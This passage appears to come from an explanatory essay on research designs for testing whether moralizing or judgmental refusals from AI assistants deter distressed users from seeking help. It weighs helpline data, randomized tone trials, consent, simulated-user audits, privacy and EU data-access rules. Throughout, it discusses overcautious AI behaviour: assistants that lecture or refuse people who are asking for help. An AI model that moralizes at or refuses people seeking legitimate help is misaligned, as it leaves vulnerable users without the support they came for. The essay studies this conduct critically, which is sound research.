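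*How does the emotive content of televised anti-smoking mass media campaigns* (Richardson, Langley and colleagues, 2014) compared the emotional tones of television advertisements using total calls to England's stop-smoking helpline in the month they were shown. Exposure equivalent to everyone seeing four hopeful advertisements was associated with 58% more calls. The same exposure to advertisements that aroused fear, guilt or disgust was associated with 3% more, which could easily have been chance, although heavier exposure did raise calls.

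This is weaker evidence against making people feel guilty than it seems, because the hopeful advertisements also explained how to quit. The difference may therefore come from content rather than tone. The two-by-two experiment would separate these effects.

Referral codes are biased mainly because people can reach the same helpline in other ways. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, a randomized trial, found that many people clicked on an advertisement for help even though a banner with a helpline number was probably on the same page. A user who resents a lecture might look up the number and call it directly, so the codes would make moralizing seem more harmful than it was. The count would also miss anyone who went to a doctor or a friend instead. Most people who see a crisis line's details after searching for suicide online don't call, according to Nepal and colleagues. Even a large study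 might therefore record few calls.

### Is it right to expose people to moralizing replies?

Deliberately lecturing someone with suicidal thoughts for research would be very hard to justify. But if a developer's assistant already moralizes, a trial could keep the existing wording for half of the users and remove the moralizing for the rest, so that nobody would get a harsher reply than they would have without the trial.

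That argument works only if the developer doesn't know which wording is better. If it already believes that the lectures are hurting people, it should remove them for everyone. A reasonable compromise is to introduce the neutral wording in stages, starting with a randomly chosen group of users. Researchers could compare the two groups for a few weeks before everyone gets the new wording.

Withholding safety advice is more serious than changing the tone, and nobody who might really have a box of lorazepam should get either of the two versions without a warning. A trial with real users should therefore give everyone the same advice and vary only the tone. Such a trial could not test whether the advice softens the effect of the judgment, but researchers could study that with people who only imagine the situation.

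The effect of a refusal's tone is, in one respect, easier to test than the effect of refusing at all. Kireyev points out that to test whether a model should refuse, researchers would have to let it answer some risky requests on purpose. In an experiment on tone, both groups get a refusal.

Consent is awkward because telling people the study is about judgmental replies would change how they react to them. The usual solution is to ask people to take part in a study of different styles of reply and explain the rest afterwards. Zheng and colleagues gave participants information and a consent form first and a debriefing at the end. This is fair to a volunteer who isn't in distress, but much less fair to a frightened person who needs help, because they may agree to anything to get an answer.

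A study could avoid some of these problems by choosing a topic that causes real shame but little danger. Researchers could recruit adults who want advice about a habit that many people hide from their doctors, such as a poor diet. The participants would have something true to disclose or hide, and a rude reply would be unlikely to put them at risk. The results might understate the effect on people with more to be ashamed of.

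Researchers can test chatbots with scripted conversations, which put nobody at risk because they involve no human participants. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 of them. Every chatbot recommended outside help, but they stopped after anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the ten refusals scripted for the user. The chatbots urged the user to get help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping them in only 2% of those. The same method could show whether assistants become more judgmental when a user resists, but not how the user would feel about it.

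Simulated users can also react to what an assistant writes. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) took simulated conversations in which a chatbot had given a worrying reply, replaced that reply with a safer one, and continued the conversation. Across 482 such branches, the chatbot's later replies were also safer, and the difference lasted for at least five turns. Researchers could swap a moralizing refusal for a neutral one in the same way and look for signs of concealment. But a simulated user can only reproduce how a model predicts people will behave, so these simulations can help researchers choose which wordings to test on people but can't replace those tests.

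### Privacy and access to the data

A record that links a refusal to someone's later searches could reveal an addiction or an abortion. Ramirez and colleagues' extension reduces the risk by removing sensitive details on the participant's own computer before sending anything. Kireyev published labels and scores without the conversations, and acknowledges that users had agreed to the release of their chats but had not specifically expected this kind of research. Helplines can protect callers by using one code for each tone of refusal rather than a separate code for each person.

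The companies that run the assistants hold almost all of the useful logs. The public collections that Kireyev used come from websites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and one of those collections has no way to identify returning users. A developer can see whether someone comes back the next day with a different story, but it has a reason not to publish evidence that its refusals hurt people.

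European law may soon help outside researchers measure the effect. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can apply for non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks (European Commission, 2025). These rules took effect on 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *DSA*, 2025). Researchers can also use the data to assess how well companies reduce those risks, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Refusals are one way of reducing risk, so a study of their side effects would seem to qualify.

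The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) describes it as the first AI chatbot to fall under the Act, so researchers can't yet count on the same access to data from its rivals. OpenAI might also argue that a rule for search engines doesn't cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* warns that researchers and regulators have little chance to check whether a company's objection to a data request is sound.

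A university could control which users get which tone by building its own assistant on a commercial model, writing the instructions that set the tone of its refusals, and recruiting people who agree to take part. Even full access to the logs wouldn't give outsiders that control. The assistant might attract tens of thousands of users, enough to study disclosure and the use of safety advice but far too few to detect a change in serious harm.
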